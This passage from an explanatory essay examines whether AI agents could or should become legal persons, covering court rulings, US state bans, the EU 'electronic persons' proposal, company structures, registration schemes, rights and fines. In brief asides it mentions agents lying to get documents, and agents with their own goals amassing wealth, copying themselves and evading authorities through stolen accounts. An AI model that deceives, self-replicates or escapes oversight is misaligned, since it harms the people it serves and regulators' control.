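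These decisions are weaker evidence about future agents than they may seem. They concerned companies, public bodies and similar entities that act through people, so judges had little reason to ask whether the entity could act by itself. They do show that American courts mostly leave it to legislatures to create new kinds of legal person. An agent that met all of Calverley's conditions would therefore probably lose in court today, and would need a new statute to become a legal person.

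### The states that have ruled it out

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), only four American states had passed laws against AI personhood as of 1 September 2026: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. The article counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022.

The earliest law against AI personhood, Idaho's, also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and public discussion at the time was mostly about animal rights and environmentalism. Utah's law forbids any governmental entity to grant AI legal personhood or recognise it. Newer bills are more specific. One in Wisconsin would have barred AI systems from marrying and declared that they aren't conscious. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill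 on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) describes Tennessee's law as excluding AI from the state's definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". A company isn't a natural person either, so that exclusion alone wouldn't stop Tennessee from treating an AI system as a legal person, as it does a company. AI Frontiers, however, describes all four laws as banning legal personhood for AI in general.

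Some of the bills' sponsors have religious reasons, such as Ohio legislator Thaddeus Claggett, who cites the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. Others want to protect children from chatbots or to stop companies from blaming their products, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills. The summary says the bills would probably do little about either problem, because a child can become attached to a chatbot that isn't a legal person, and courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm.

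The laws change little for now, since AI systems had no legal personality already. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising it, which seemed unlikely anyway given the 53 decisions. A legislature can repeal a statute, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it complains that the laws close the question permanently. Repeal may be politically hard, though, especially if a bill has also declared that no AI system is conscious.

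### "Electronic persons"

Chesterman distinguishes two kinds of reason for the law to recognise a new kind of person. An instrumental reason is that recognition would be useful to others, as with companies. An inherent reason is that the entity deserves recognition. Calverley's argument relies on an inherent reason, while most recent proposals rely on instrumental ones.

The best-known proposal came from the European Parliament, which in February 2017 asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated robots a legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be regarded as tools in somebody else's hands. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the aim of such a status as pragmatic, because it would give victims a legal person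 to claim compensation from even if nobody was at fault for what an AI system did.

Many AI experts wrote to the Commission to oppose the idea, and it was never adopted. The most influential objection came from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who argued in 2017 that companies would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. Chesterman makes the same point, arguing that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say the car should pay for an accident, even though the car owns nothing.

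Suppose a law required each robot to have 10,000 euros in an account, and one robot did 500,000 euros of damage. If only the robot were liable, the victim would go uncompensated for 490,000 euros. The law could instead require the manufacturer to insure the robot for the full amount, but that insurance would protect the victim whether or not the robot were a legal person.

This danger has already arisen with the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments with its own legal personality, which borrowed heavily to trade in tin. When the price collapsed in the 1980s, it couldn't pay its debts. Its creditors tried to sue the member governments, which had plenty of money, but the English courts held that the debts belonged to the Council alone.

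The objection is strong against any scheme in which the robot pays instead of people, but weaker if the robot pays as well as people, and a legislature could write the law that way. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make an AI system a person, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now, which seems about right for present systems. Desai and Riedl also oppose legal personhood for AI agents, however closely the agents resemble human ones, because people should remain responsible for what agents do.

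Much of what people want from personhood is available without it, for instance by treating programs as legal agents, as Chopra and White propose. *Rights For Autonomous Artificial Agents?*, which draws on their work, leaves open whether some programs should later get limited personhood, as companies did, because that would be a practical decision rather than a rise in status. Chesterman lists a similar status as one option, in which an agent could act for a human but never in its own name. That would be enough for a booking agent to buy a traveller's ticket.

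### Personhood through companies

An agent might not need a new law to get some of the powers of a legal person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that American law already allows an autonomous system to direct a limited liability company. The company's operating agreement could require it to do whatever a given program decides. The program would then control a legal person without being one itself. Lynn LoPucki replied that such companies could put algorithms beyond the effective reach of regulators.

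AI Frontiers observes that the state bans don't address whether a non-person can run a company, and suggests that somebody might try it and produce useful evidence. It would be strange if a state forbade an agent to own a bank account but let it control a company that owns them.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes using companies deliberately, with safeguards. An AI system would act through an operating company set up for a particular purpose. A human-controlled holding company would own the operating company, keep formal liability, and be able to veto decisions or shut the system down. Brensing reports that a pilot with limited companies in the European Union is under development.

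Brensing answers Bryson, Diamantis and Grant by saying that this structure adds a responsible party without removing any. At present, a victim may have to work out which of several developers, data suppliers and users caused the harm. Under Brensing's scheme, the victim would more easily know whom to sue: the operating company. Courts could also hold the holding company liable if someone had used the operating company to evade the law. But courts rarely hold a company's owners liable, so the victim's compensation depends on how firmly the holding company has accepted liability in advance. If it has accepted full liability, the operating company mostly serves as a convenient defendant to name in the claim.

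Brensing also gives a moral argument, based on the costs of two possible mistakes:

- If we give legal status to a system that doesn't matter morally, we waste resources and make the law more complicated.
- If we deny status to a system that does matter morally, we may cause serious suffering that we can't undo.

Because the second mistake could be much worse, Brensing argues for creating institutions for AI before we know whether it is conscious. The reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't support this particular institution very well. The operating company's ability to own property and sign contracts wouldn't stop anyone from mistreating a conscious system, and the human in charge could still switch the system off. A law against cruelty to such systems would address the risk more directly, and wouldn't require them to be legal persons.

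Another difficulty is deciding which agent is the person. A company has one entry in a register, but people can easily copy, split or delete an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a legal entity with human owners and a secure system of governance. The law would attribute the actions of many short-lived copies to one lasting A-corp. The need to identify agents may be the best practical reason for using companies, but it applies equally to agents with very little autonomy, because copies of a simple booking program are as hard to tell apart as copies of a highly autonomous agent.

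### Who answers when nobody is in charge?

Shruti Rajagopalan thinks the debate about personhood is about the wrong question. In a 2026 paper introduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she argues that non-human legal persons have worked for two thousand years because humans acted on their behalf. Companies have directors, and Hindu idols and rivers have guardians. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace these people, but a software agent may have nobody in that role.

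She divides agents into those that one firm builds and runs, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. For the last group, she finds that agency law, negligence and three other kinds of liability all fail because there is nobody to hold liable. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't help, since the lawsuit would have a named defendant, but the agent would have no representative or assets, and the court would have no way to stop it.

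Her alternative borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars. It consists of registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. A registered agent would be backed by somebody who could pay, and the authorities could suspend it.

The people behind the most dangerous agents might not register them. Registration might still work if banks, shops and cloud providers had to refuse unregistered agents, much as an unregistered aircraft has trouble landing at a commercial airport. An agent that couldn't pay for computing would struggle to keep running. But some agents would get through, perhaps by using stolen accounts, and the authorities would need ways to find and stop them, whatever their legal status.

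For Calverley, an agent that shapes its own desires has a better claim to personhood, whereas Rajagopalan's approach depends on whether a human will answer for the agent. Her hardest category would include a very simple program that somebody set running and abandoned, but not a highly independent agent with a known and insured operator.

### Rights without moral worth

Legal rights can come separately, so an agent might have a few without being a person in the full sense. Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, give four arguments for such rights, none of which requires an agent to be conscious:

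- **Derivative:** agency law gives human agents certain rights because they act for somebody else, and some of these might apply to software agents.
- **Diffusion:** agents are becoming so common in social life that the law needs a way to make sense of what they do.
- **Distinction:** agents may have abilities that justify rights independently, such as helping large groups of people to coordinate.
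- **Devolution:** rights for agents could counterbalance the power of the companies that control AI.

The derivative argument fits a booking agent best. If its operator may cancel a ticket within 24 hours, it would be useful if the agent could cancel it for her. But the right is hers, and the agent only exercises it. The diffusion argument shows that the law needs some rule for what agents do. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's model law is one such rule, and it attributes an agent's actions to the person who uses the agent.

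A more basic problem with the devolution argument is that a right held by the agent would limit the developer only if the agent were already independent of the developer. Suppose a booking agent had a legal right to refuse its developer's instruction to favour one airline. The developer could train the agent never to use that right. If the operator instead had a right to an agent that doesn't favour an airline, she would be protected even if the agent weren't independent, because she could complain to a regulator herself.

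Su and Teo also consider the objection that legal duties might achieve the same goals. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed that agents should have duties, including a duty to refuse unlawful instructions, but no rights. Under such a duty, the program in Calverley's first story would have to give up on the document rather than lie to get it. But since the program couldn't pay a penalty, the duty would in practice be a standard for its developer to build in.

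### Could a fine deter a program?

The strongest practical case for personhood may be that it would give agents a reason to obey the law. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that it could be useful to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts. As AI Frontiers explains the idea, an agent with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could punish it by taking those resources away. The agent would only have to prefer keeping its resources, and wouldn't need to be conscious or feel fear.

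This argument depends on autonomy much more than the others do. A fine deters people by threatening what they want. If an agent wants only what its operator wants, fining the agent is at best a way of fining the operator. For example, if a court took 1,000 euros from a traveller's booking agent for lying about a funeral, the agent would have 1,000 euros less to spend on her flights. The court could instead fine the traveller or the developer, since either can change how the agent behaves.

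Fining the former operator of an agent with goal autonomy might not affect the agent, so a penalty on the agent itself could deter it where no other penalty would. But letting it own property would help it pursue goals that nobody else shares. It could accumulate wealth, make copies of itself and, if the law allowed, have each copy vote. AI Frontiers acknowledges these risks and says it is still unclear whether personhood would make such agents safer. It suggests narrower bans, for example on voting by AI systems, while researchers test limited forms of legal status on a small scale.

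The agents that legal incentives suit best are therefore also the most dangerous to give property. A faithful booking agent is less dangerous in this way, but there is also less reason to make it a legal person, because the law can deal with its operator, who already is one.
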